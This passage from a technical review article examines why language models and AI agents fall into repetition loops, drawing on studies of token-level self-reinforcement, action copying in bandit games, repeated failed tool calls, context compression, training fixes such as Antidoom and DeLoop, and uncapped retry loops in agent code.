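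Pipis and colleagues reproduced this climb by replacing one training walk in a thousand with a walk that goes back and forth endlessly between the start and the root. The network still behaved normally at first, but once it had gone back several times, the probability of going back again rose towards 1. They call this a catalyst because it strengthens a loop that has begun for another reason. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns from the root rose from 6.16 to 33.52, and the share of successful walks fell from 19.83% to 9.95%.

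A short calculation shows why so few examples are enough. An ordinary training walk goes back from the root with probability 0.3, and a looping one always does. Counting only the choices at the root, the odds that a walk is a looping one after $k$ returns in a row are

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times\left(\frac{1}{0.3}\right)^{k}$$

This gives a probability of 4% after three returns, 58% after six and 99% after ten. A network that predicts its training data well should therefore give a high probability to a long loop continuing. Greedy decoding produced these returns for a different reason, but the context is the same.

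This experiment makes it more plausible that models learn the self-reinforcement effect from the few loops in their training text, but it doesn't show that real models do, and a general copying mechanism could have the same result. The catalyst was also weaker in the second toy task, where one training walk in a hundred had to be a loop. The change had little effect on the output at higher temperatures because sampling usually broke the repetition before the probabilities could build up.

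### Going in circles before repeating a word

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether real models also get stuck before they start to copy. It used LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Some require calculating hundreds of decimal places of a square root or a quotient. Others are long logic puzzles, such as working out which of 30 people in a circle are lying. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat.

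They found that entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, fell sharply towards zero when word-for-word repetition began. Pipis and colleagues describe a more gradual rise in confidence. The two accounts may differ mainly in where they place the start of the loop, because the model may repeat the same ideas for a while before it repeats a passage exactly.

Duan and colleagues found evidence of this in statement loops. They sorted the sentences of a response into 200 groups by the model's internal state as it wrote them. In the looping responses they show, the text began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording still varied. Many of these sentences expressed doubt, such as "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." Self-reinforcement of exact wording doesn't easily explain a cycle in which the wording changes.

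Duan and colleagues conclude that statement loops begin at an impasse, where the model can't find a solution but doesn't stop. Words such as "Wait" and "But" became more frequent just before the repetition, and the model gave more weight to earlier occurrences of them. They call these words drivers of the loop, but the evidence is only a correlation. A model that is stuck on a problem would probably write "Wait" more often even if the word had no effect on what followed.

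A model's internal states can also help predict a loop. Across eight models, a detector using these states flagged 64% to 76% of looping responses before the exact repetition began, on average 36 to 51 sentences ahead. It also flagged 24% to 34% of responses that never looped. The detector may simply be weak, or models may often go in circles for a while and then recover.

Duan and colleagues suggest that loops persist because of the attention heads, which in the models they examined give most weight to the very beginning of the text and the most recent 128 tokens. This pattern is normal and usually harmless, but once repeated text fills the recent stretch, the model draws on little else. They didn't test this explanation by altering the attention, but they did insert the sentence "Conclude now and provide the answer." into responses that were about to loop or already looping. For one 7-billion-parameter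 model, inserting it at the early alarm raised the share of responses that finished their reasoning from 80% to 88%. This fits the idea that loops become harder to escape as they continue, but the increase amounts to about four more responses in a sample of 50.

### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less than smaller ones in the same family. For three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on output from its R1 model, the looping rate under greedy decoding fell from 76% at 1.5 billion parameters to 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. We would expect this if loops come from steps that a model failed to learn. But Duan and colleagues reported no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation, and concluded that limited capacity isn't the cause.

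Their own figures suggest that the answer depends on the kind of loop. These are the rates on LoopBench at a temperature of 0.6:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

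In both families, statement loops become less common as models get larger. Numerical loops show no such trend, and in Qwen3 they become more common. Counting both kinds of loop together hides this difference. So does comparing models from different families, because they differ in much more than size.

The benchmark can also count a correct answer as a numerical loop. It treats a run of repeated digits as a loop if the run is longer than 500 tokens, on the grounds that no problem needs more than 500 digits. But one of its sample problems asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer would end in 700 zeros, which would count as a loop for a model that treats each digit as a token.

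Other recent work mostly suggests that larger models loop less. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives loop rates for six models after the same kind of training on instructions and responses. The rate was 31.1% for the smallest, with 0.9 billion parameters, and 5.4% for the largest, with 375 billion. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) links loops to responses that use up their whole reasoning budget, and larger Qwen models produced such responses less often on programming tasks. But the benefit can level off. *ARBOR* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and finds that larger models show less of three of the four kinds of repetition in their reasoning, with most of the reduction between 1.7 and 8 billion.

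Distilling a larger model into a smaller one doesn't always lead to more loops. On LoopBench, a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had distilled from a newer R1 looped in 15.4% of responses, about half the rate of the ordinary Qwen3-8B. The effect presumably depends on how well the student can learn what the teacher does.

### Retraining the token that opens a loop

If a loop has a definite starting point, changing what the model does there should prevent it. Liquid AI's July 2026 article *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes a method called Antidoom that does this. A program searches a model's responses for passages that repeat at least four times in a row and finds the first token of the first repeat. Training then lowers that token's probability relative to up to 20 alternatives that were already likely at that point, while keeping the model's other predictions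 close to what they were.

The share of looping responses fell from 10.2% to 1.4% for an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, one of the company's own models, and from 22.9% to 1% for Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. The method also works on much larger models. *Jais 3* reports that applying it to all six of its models cut the average rate from 13.8% to 1.2% on prompts not used in the training. Its 7-billion-parameter model had looped in 18.8% of responses at a temperature of 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6. After the training, the rate was below 2% at every temperature tested.

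These results show that most of the loops were avoidable. The models had other plausible continuations, and a small push towards them was usually enough to prevent a loop, even under greedy decoding. Benchmark scores also rose, which Liquid AI attributes entirely to the reduction in looping. If that is right, the loops had been preventing the models from giving answers they could otherwise reach.

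The results are weaker evidence of why the model reached that point. Antidoom retrains the token that starts the second copy, so the model has already written the passage once. The training may weaken the tendency to copy without affecting whatever led the model back to the same passage. It also adjusts weights throughout the model, so it could make later copies less likely as well as the first. One could check this by running Xu and colleagues' pasting test before and after the training.

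The tokens that open loops don't look like a root cause either. In LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" was the most common, opening 11.4% of loops. "Wait" and "But" together opened only about 5%, although they may matter more in the earlier phase, when a model is going in circles without repeating itself exactly. Liquid AI also found that after one round of training, other tokens could start loops elsewhere, so a second round was sometimes useful.

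Lazaridis and colleagues also used Antidoom on the Qwen model whose responses often ran to the token limit even without repetition. Those responses may have needed more tokens, or the model may have been as stuck as before without repeating itself. The method made no overall difference on one of the Gemma 4 models, with 18 loops in 96 responses both before and after. The team had far fewer training examples for that model, which could explain the failure.

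## Do agents copy their own past actions in the same way?

Action copying means choosing an action because it is frequent or recent in the context, whatever its results were. It is similar to a model copying sentences, except that a repeated action produces a result as well as making the context longer. That result could lead the agent to try something else. If the agent repeats the action anyway, it may be copying its own past actions.

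### A game with ten buttons

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested for action copying with a bandit game, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from ten buttons. Each button pays a random amount around a fixed average that the player doesn't know, so a good player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

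Schmied and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters as the players. To test for copying, they gave a model a history of two to ten random button presses, repeated the last press up to 100 more times, and computed how likely the model was to press each button next. This closely resembles the pasting test of Xu and colleagues, but repeats a button press instead of a sentence.

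When another button in the history had paid better, the 2-billion-parameter model still chose the repeated button 96% of the time. It became more certain as the repetitions increased. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the repeated button 14% of the time, not much more than the 10% expected from random presses, and it became less certain with more repetitions. It mostly chose the button that had paid best so far. Schmied and colleagues call this greedy behaviour, which is unrelated to greedy decoding.

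A copying model and a greedy model can both end up pressing one button over and over, but for different reasons. Suppose the history contains 30 presses of blue with an average reward of 0.1 and a single press of green with a reward of 0.9. The copying model presses blue because it appears most often, while the greedy model presses green because its average reward is higher. If each blue press had given a reward of 2, both models would press blue. Greedy repetition therefore depends on the rewards, and a steady preference for higher rewards is enough to explain it.

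The greedy model explores too little. When the 27-billion-parameter model played freely, it tried only 6.5 of the ten buttons on average, and hardly any new ones after the first ten presses. Staying with a familiar button can make sense near the end of a game, but not with 40 presses left. The smallest model tried four buttons. Without written reasoning before each press, each of the three models tried only about 2.5.

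Larger models can repeat their choices just as persistently. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek on two buttons that gave equal rewards. The models almost always pressed the button called X first, and its early rewards led them to keep pressing it, while human players divided their presses about evenly. Unlike the histories that Schmied and colleagues constructed, free play can't separate copying past actions from choosing the most rewarded one, because a button that a player keeps pressing becomes both the most frequent and the most rewarded.

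### Knowing the right button and pressing another

Schmied and colleagues also checked whether the 27-billion-parameter model explored too little because it didn't know how to explore. They asked it to apply a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB adds a bonus to each button's average payout, and the bonus shrinks as the player presses that button more often. A button the player has never pressed gets an infinite value, so the player always tries it first. The model had to write out these values and press the button with the highest one.

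In its written calculations, the agent identified the right button 87% of the time, but in most of those cases it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives this share as 64%. Its results section gives 58%, and reports that the agent pressed the right button in only 21% of those cases.

Once a player has tried all ten buttons, pressing the one with the best results so far counts as correct. So in each of these greedy presses, the algorithm would have pressed an untried button, but the model pressed one it had already tried.

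*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes a similar gap in models that choose which candidates to test next. Reasoning models often wrote that they intended to explore, but this intent did not correlate with how rare or new their choices were. The correlation became positive when they had a tool that estimated uncertainty. The paper concludes that the models lacked the ability to carry out their intention. That explanation fits the button game less well, because the model had already worked out which button to press and only had to name it. In both cases, the agent's written reasoning does not reliably explain why it repeats itself.

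Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded payouts in the game, reduced both kinds of repetition in the smallest model. With up to ten repetitions in the history, the model chose the repeated button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but the rate stayed high with many repetitions. In free play, the share of buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points to about half, and to 70% when the training also rewarded the model for each new button it tried.

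Making the models try every button once at the start was a much simpler change, and it helped the most. The 27-billion-parameter model then played almost as well as UCB, so it could evidently use the payouts once it had seen them.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

A bad choice in the button game still earns some reward, but an agent's tool call can fail outright, and one would expect the error message to discourage a second attempt. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tests this on six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using simulated office tools such as a calendar and a contact list. Gumaan altered correct calls so that they would fail, for example by leaving out a required argument, then compared how likely a model was to write the faulty call with and without that call and its error message already in the context.

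The failed call became more likely in every model. When the models chose among four candidate calls, its average probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find out why, Gumaan also replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no sign of success or failure. Let $P_0$ be the probability of the faulty call before the attempt, $P_n$ its probability after the call and the neutral reply, and $P_f$ its probability after the call and the error message. Then

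$$\log\frac{P_f}{P_0}=\log\frac{P_n}{P_0}+\log\frac{P_f}{P_n}$$

The term with $P_n/P_0$ measures the effect of the call's presence, and the term with $P_f/P_n$ measures the added effect of the error message. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model, these terms are 11.7 and 2.2. The error message therefore made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because it repeats the names of the tool and the argument. In a further test on repairing short Python programs, error messages pushed the models away from the failed program, but the effect of copying was many times larger. Overall, Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to copying.

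The remedies support this. Replacing the failed call in the context with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, but an instruction not to repeat failed calls did not reduce it.

A higher probability doesn't always change what the model does, though. Under greedy decoding, the models wrote the failed call word for word in 19% of cases after the attempt and in none before it. Nearly all of these cases came from the three SmolLM2 models. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B never repeated the call exactly, although its probability rose in those models too.

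Larger models also copied less. Within the SmolLM2 family, the copying term fell from 21.7 at 135 million parameters to 11.7 at 1.7 billion. The error-message term hardly changed, so the larger models didn't make better use of the error. A trend line through all six models reaches zero copying at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on it, because leaving out a single model can move that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion.

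### A web agent stopped in the middle of a loop

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on loops that had arisen in real runs. They had agents carry out tasks on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, and searched the logs for repeated actions. They checked by hand that the agent, not the website, was at fault. When an agent had taken the same action three times, they saved its full context and asked other models for the next step. They also saved some runs after the sixth repetition. All models ran at a temperature of 0.

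In one case, an agent looking for an order from April 2023 clicked the same nonexistent link three times, although its stated reason changed each time. It said it was going to page 2 of the order history, then back to page 1, then to page 2 again.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three types of response. A model may repeat the action without noticing the repetition, change course and acknowledge the repetition, or change course without mentioning it. They count the last type as incomplete, since the change might be luck. For each model they report the share of repeats and an average score, in which the three types count 0, 1 and 0.5. All three shares follow from these two numbers, and here they are for seven of the thirteen models, rounded:

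| Model | Repeats again | Changes and acknowledges it | Changes without comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59% | 38% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 54% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 59% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31% | 58% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 72% | 5% |

Another model, o4-mini, sorted the responses into types. In a check across the whole benchmark, it agreed with human judges about 76% of the time. It is probably more reliable at judging whether an action is the same than whether the tested model noticed.

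Size made little difference here, as Qwen2.5-72B repeated the action almost as often as Qwen2.5-7B, which has a tenth as many parameters. Reasoning may matter more, since DeepSeek's reasoning model repeated the action in 21% of cases and its ordinary chat model in 42%. However, the DeepSeek results are incomplete because some of the saved contexts were too long for those models.

These repeats may not be copying. A model may misread the page in the same way as the agent that got stuck. If so, it might click on the missing link even if it had never seen the earlier clicks. Zhang and colleagues didn't include a version of each case without the repetitions, so the test shows how often models fail to leave a loop but not what keeps them in it.

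### Long histories and earlier mistakes

An agent that runs for days accumulates far more history than this. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that Joel Zhang, an outside developer, built to play the video game Pokémon Blue with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It first finished the game after 813 hours. The model accepts more than a million tokens, but once the context grew well beyond 100,000, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans.

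Google calls this observation anecdotal, and its report gives no count of the repeats. The agent could also call on a separately prompted copy of the same model to find routes through mazes, and this copy found routes of up to 150 actions even though it often worked with more than 100,000 tokens. A long context alone evidently doesn't prevent planning, so the problem may be a context full of the agent's own past actions.

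Keeping less of the history isn't a simple solution, since losing the record of an action can also lead an agent to repeat it. According to *DeLoop*, loops persist even with summaries designed to preserve past actions.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a history's length from the effect of its content in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then gave them one word per turn and asked them to keep a running total. The researchers edited the models' earlier answers to control how many were wrong. They counted a later answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

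When the history contained no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect after 100 turns. Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors, and larger models were no less affected. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes these models less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context, so they reason through each turn afresh.

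This effect is broader than action copying. The models made new mistakes in their sums instead of repeating an old answer, as if continuing the record of someone who is bad at arithmetic. Still, it shows that a model's past behaviour can influence what it does next at sizes where the bias towards frequent buttons had mostly gone.

### How much do newer models copy?

The Gemma 2 models date from 2024 and are small compared with the models behind most of today's agents. Newer studies have looked at related forms of copying instead of rerunning the button test.

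In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer into a conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion, and asked the question again. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Performance fell by 38% on problems about geometric shapes and by 40% on coding problems, and the models often repeated the wrong answer. Models with 2 to 4 billion parameters did worse as the number of wrong answers grew from one to five. But nothing in these conversations marked the answer as wrong, so a model could reasonably take it as evidence of the right answer, which an agent could not do with a call it has just seen fail.

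Frequency alone still has an effect. In *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B written instructions for simulated household tasks. They varied how often the instructions mentioned an object, such as a microwave, while keeping their length and the situation the same. With more mentions, the model more strongly favoured an action involving that object, even though the action was impossible at that point. In a related test, the actions were possible but wrong for that step, and the model chose them more often when the instructions had more mentions.

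When Yang and colleagues gave the model the same instructions as an image, most of the effect disappeared, although the model could still tell which object came up most often. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B showed the same pattern. The mentions were in instructions rather than a record of the agent's own actions, so this is not quite action copying. Still, it suggests that repeated text can influence the actions of models as large as those that showed little copying in the button test. The payouts in that test gave the model a clear reason to press something else. Larger models may still have the tendency to copy, but need less evidence than smaller ones to overcome it.

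The evidence for action copying is therefore strongest in models of up to about 2 billion parameters, which copy even when the results are plainly bad. Larger models copy less, and reinforcement learning and written reasoning seem to reduce copying further. Most of the evidence on the largest current models shows repetition without establishing its cause. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), which has models travel from one Wikipedia article to another by following links, includes two games in which Gemini 3 went in circles. In one game, the model noticed the loop, corrected its choice and reached the target, but in the other it made the same decision at several steps and never escaped the loop.

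## What else makes an agent repeat an action?

An agent can copy an earlier action only if that action is in its context. But it can also repeat an action because the program shortened the context and removed the record of that action.

### A lost record

Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a collection of coding problems turned into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. Whenever the context exceeded 4,096 tokens, the program kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and had the model summarise everything in between. They reconstructed 300 of these shortened histories, each ending just before the agent chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the agent's most recent completed call and its result and one without, then sampled the next action eight times from each version.

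The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record present and in 48.8% with the record removed.

The self-reinforcement effect predicts the reverse. If the agent were copying, deleting the earlier call should have made a repeat less likely, but it made a repeat about fifteen times as likely. The obvious explanation is that the agent called because it needed the result, and without the result it has to call again.

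The test only measures a net effect, though. An earlier call could encourage a repeat by being in the context and discourage it much more by supplying the result. Another experiment separates the two. Chen and colleagues took 150 points at which the agent had started to loop, and 80 points at which it was reasonable to make the call again because the same call had already returned different results. They varied what the context contained and measured how often the agent made the call:

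| Context | Points where the agent looped | Points where a retry was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| History before the agent first made the call | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| Same, plus a note that it had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| Same, but the note also gives the result | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| Full history | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Full history without the earlier call and its result | 53.3% | 64.8% |

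The agent repeated the call much less often when it was given the call's result, but merely mentioning the call made almost no difference. The wording mattered little. In a similar test, the agent repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record and in 17.6% with a one-line statement that it had already run the call and received that result.

None of this looks like copying. But each test mainly varied a single earlier call, and self-reinforcement grows with the number of copies, so the results are better evidence about how loops start than about how they persist. They also don't contradict Gumaan's finding that a failed call becomes more likely once it is in the context. Gumaan's models were much smaller, and a failed call leaves the agent without the result it needed.

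Losing the record can also make loops more common over whole runs. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when the program compressed the context. On the tasks long enough to trigger compression, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs without it and 61.9% with it. Llama-3.1-8B, however, looped in about 44% of runs either way, so something else must cause most of its loops.

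### Loops with the record in view

Qwen3-8B loops in 29.0% of runs even when it has its full history, so a lost record can't explain those loops. Even under compression, 25.2% of runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context. In another 32.1%, the program had summarised every call that the agent later repeated. Compression therefore seems to add loops to those that would occur anyway.

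It may seem odd that an agent that repeats its last call only 3.3% of the time loops in 29.0% of its runs. But a run with the full history has about 12 actions, and a single repeat is enough for it to count as looping. With a 3.3% chance of a repeat at each of the 11 actions after the first, the share of looping runs would be

$$1-0.967^{11}\approx 0.31$$

This comparison is rough, because the 3.3% comes from compressed histories and covers only the latest call. Still, occasional slips could produce about as many looping runs as Chen and colleagues observed, but not as many repeats. Independent slips at this rate would give about 1.2 repeats per looping run, while the reported figures imply about 2.8. Either one repeat makes the next more likely, as copying would, or the agent sometimes gets into situations where it keeps making the same choice.

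Token-level repetition doesn't seem to be the main cause. The agent normally used greedy decoding, and raising the temperature to 0.7 should have helped if the agent were getting stuck on a string of tokens. Instead, the share of looping runs under compression rose from 57.3% to 63.3%. With a repetition penalty, it was 65.7%. Each setting had only one run per task, so the increases may partly be noise, but there is no sign of improvement.

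Reminding the agent of its past actions didn't help much either. It looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs when its summaries listed those actions. Chen and colleagues also tried a blocker, which refuses any call the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker.

That comparison is limited because the agent is warned only after it first proposes a repeat, and one proposal is enough for the task to count. The number of proposals per task is a better measure, and it fell only from 5.29 to 4.77. The agent therefore often proposed a repeat again after the program had given it both the result and a warning. This suggests that a lost record isn't the only cause, although later summaries may have dropped some of the warnings.

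### What the training fix changes

*DeLoop* describes a training method that uses the agent's own loops. The method pairs each looping action with the first later action in the same run that was different and didn't loop. Training makes the later action more likely relative to the looping one in the context where the agent looped. After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of compressed runs instead of 57.3%. It solved about as many tasks as before, roughly a quarter, in 4.67 steps on average instead of 15.

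The loops were therefore avoidable, but this doesn't show that the agent now makes better use of its record. At the 150 looping points, it also repeated calls less often without the record, with the rate falling from 53.3% to 20.7%. At the points where a retry was reasonable, its repeat rate with the full history fell from 51.7% to 36.1%. In a test at 250 other looping points, the trained model was no more likely to choose the action that had originally ended the loop, but it submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%.

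So part of what the model learned was to stop sooner. A short argument by Chen and colleagues shows why this would reduce loops. Suppose that, given everything the model can see, each action it takes after compression has at least a probability $\delta$ of being a repeat. If it makes at most $\varepsilon$ repeats per task on average, the average number of actions it can take after compression is at most

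$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

With $\delta=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, that is only 2.5 actions. An agent that can't tell repeats from new actions can reduce looping only by taking fewer actions. The training shortened runs, but it also reduced looping among runs of similar length. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the share that looped fell from 69.1% to 29.2%.

### A result that settles nothing

An ambiguous result can leave an agent unable to tell whether to try again, even with a complete record. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026), a post by Armin Catovic, describes a data agent at the company Funnel that executed the same successful database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. Both runs used GLM-5.2, an open model. In one of them (the post doesn't specify which), the agent was trying to get more data from a tool that only ever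 showed a preview of 20 rows.

The agent had reason to run the query a second time because it needed more rows, the query had succeeded, and no error message indicated that the tool would never show the rest. armincat points out that a call can succeed without being useful. The post puts much of the blame on unclear tool descriptions and the lack of any safeguard against repeated calls.

But an ambiguous result doesn't explain the hundredth attempt well, because the earlier results, if they were still in the context, were good evidence of what the next one would be. The model also made a difference. Funnel had assigned tasks at random to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8, and Opus worked around most of the problems with the tools and instructions. The unclear preview may have started the loop while something else kept it going, such as copying, a shortened context or a judgement that never changed.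 The post doesn't include a transcript that could settle this.

### The same judgement in the same situation

A judgement that never changes is enough to keep a loop going. Suppose an agent's choice depends only on the current state $s$, so it always takes the action $a=\pi(s)$. If the action leaves the state unchanged, the agent will repeat it forever. If the choice is partly random and the agent picks that action with probability $p$ each time, it will repeat the action $p/(1-p)$ more times on average. This can happen without earlier copies of the action in the context, and $p$ stays the same however long the loop has lasted, whereas self-reinforcement would make it rise.

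Real agents also have their history in context, but an agent that gives that history little weight, or misreads the situation the same way each time, will behave much like this.

*TIDE* (2026), a method for analysing the logs of agents, defines loops by the states an agent passes through. A cycle is a series of actions that ends in the state where it began, or a single action that changes nothing. It becomes a loop only if the agent immediately goes through the same cycle again, since an agent that has returned to an earlier state may still take a new path from there. (This rule would catch the hotel agent on its second time round, provided the program could recognise which hotel it held.)

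The share of actions that fall in such loops varies widely between models. In FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes, it was 63.3% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 32.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Larger models usually loop less, but Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had a higher rate in the same game (37.7%) than Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

The models were also more certain of their actions during loops than at other times, which *TIDE* interprets as overconfidence. A confident but mistaken judgement could explain this, but so could copying, because self-reinforcement also makes a model more certain. An average over all the steps of a loop can't show whether the confidence came before the repetition.

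Results from agents that operate a desktop computer are easier to connect to a fixed judgement. For four of the five agents tested, clicks made up about half of all looping actions, which *TIDE* attributes to difficulty finding the right spot on the screen. A click that misses usually leaves the screen unchanged, so the agent gets the same picture and may well aim at the same spot again.

If an unchanged observation keeps a loop going, changing the observation should help break it, even if the change is an error. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, tested this with a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Whether a part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the agent has to work out these hidden connections by trial and error. In a simulated version, GPT-4o chose one part at a time for up to 20 steps. With a set probability, the program reported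 the opposite of what had happened, for example that a part had moved when it had not.

With accurate reports, the agent solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were wrong, it succeeded about 2.85 times as often, and repeated sequences of actions were about 26% less common. Zenkri and Brock suggest that when an attempt to move a part fails, an accurate report shows the same state as before, so the agent has no new reason to try something else. False reports can disrupt the repetition by accident.

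This may be right, but their measure of loops is weak evidence for it. They counted a loop whenever any sequence of three or more actions appeared twice in a trial. An agent that picked at random among the four parts for 20 steps would do this in roughly 75% of trials, close to the 80% that GPT-4o reached with accurate reports. Successful trials also end early, which leaves less time for a sequence to recur, so the higher success rate could partly explain the drop in loops. False reports would also make the context less repetitive, so the experiment can't distinguish a fixed judgement from copying.

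### When is it reasonable to try again?

Some repetition is simply good sense. Suppose a call fails, and the problem is equally likely to be permanent, such as a wrong address, or temporary, such as an overloaded server. If it is temporary, each retry has a 70% chance of working. A permanent problem makes every retry fail, while a temporary one makes $n$ retries in a row fail with probability $0.3^n$. After $n$ failed retries, the probability that the problem is permanent is therefore

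$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 0.3^n}=\frac{1}{1+0.3^n}$$

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the problem is permanent | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% |
| 1 | 77% | 16% |
| 2 | 92% | 6% |
| 3 | 97% | 2% |

If the downside of retrying a failed server call is a twentieth as large as the benefit of success, an agent should retry as long as the chance of success is above 5%. It should retry three times and then stop. If every attempt fails, the log will contain four identical calls, each with the same error, even though the agent acted sensibly and had a steady preference for getting the answer. A tenth retry would be much harder to justify unless the agent had waited long enough for the server to recover.

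Qwen3-8B seems to distinguish somewhat between reasonable retries and loops. With its full history, it repeated the call in 51.7% of samples at points where a retry was reasonable and 16.5% at looping points. Without the earlier call and its result, these rates were much closer, at 64.8% and 53.3%. So the record both discourages repetition and helps the agent tell when a repeat might be useful.

We can't make this distinction by counting repeated calls. In hacking tests by Seah and colleagues, a model they call Model E made the same call three or more times in a row in 28.9% of runs, and another, Model F, did so in 12.4%. Some of these repeats may have been reasonable responses to a faulty test environment. The agent found missing or unusable files in about half of the runs that the researchers scanned for such problems, and internet access failures affected almost all of the hard tasks.

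However, most of Model E's persistence achieved little. Doubling its token limit barely improved its success rate on the harder of the two sets of puzzles. Seah and colleagues also found that Model E repeated its reasoning almost word for word in 55.3% of its runs, compared with 3.6% of Model F's. This would fit either a fixed judgement or a model copying its own text. Model F also had fewer opportunities to repeat itself, because it gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, compared with fewer than 10% for Model E.

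### Programs with no stopping rule

Sometimes the program around the model causes the repetition. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles that could keep calling a model or a tool without an effective limit. Their analysis tool flagged 74 cases, and they confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. The most common type, with 17 cases, was a retry loop with no cap. These faults could cause endless runs, but the researchers didn't measure how often they do.

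In one of the projects, the program asks a model for a plan and checks whether it can read the answer. If it can't, it discards the error and asks again, with no limit on attempts. The program does this regardless of the model's preferences. If the prompt stays the same and the program uses greedy decoding, the model will probably give the same unreadable answer every time. In another project, an assistant that gets an empty reply from the model adds the message "Respond with a real output." and asks again. The context grows with every attempt, so copying could eventually help sustain a loop that the program started.

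Most agent frameworks let developers set a maximum number of steps, but the limit only works if it covers the part of the program that repeats. Hou and colleagues point out that a cap on one agent's turns doesn't help if an outer loop keeps starting that agent again. Their search left out agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code. For Funnel's data agent, a cap on identical queries would have ended the run long before the 254th query, but the agent would still have had only 20 rows.

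## Do language models have cyclic preferences that could drive a loop?

Unlike the causes described so far, a decision-level cycle requires an agent to have circular preferences, because the agent returns to an earlier state by preferring the next option at each step for what it leads to. The invented hotel agent loops this way. Researchers can look for circular preferences without waiting for a loop by asking a model to choose between two options at a time and checking whether its answers fit a ranking.

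### How many cycles would chance produce?

Three options make three pairs, each with two possible answers, so there are eight patterns of answers. Six of them fit a ranking, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A model that answers at random will therefore produce a cycle in about a quarter of all triples, even though it has no preferences.

A model that does have a ranking will also produce some cycles if its answers vary. Suppose it ranks A above B and B above C. It makes each of these two choices with probability $p$, and chooses A over C with probability $r$. If it answers each question once, the chance of a cycle is

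$$p^2(1-r)+(1-p)^2r$$

With $p=0.6$ and $r=0.7$, the chance of a cycle is 22%, almost as high as for random answers. With $p=0.9$ and $r=0.99$, it is 1.8%. A model may therefore produce many cycles only because it is nearly indifferent between the options, or few only because it is decisive. A count of cycles is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many noise alone would produce.

### Fewer cycles in more capable models

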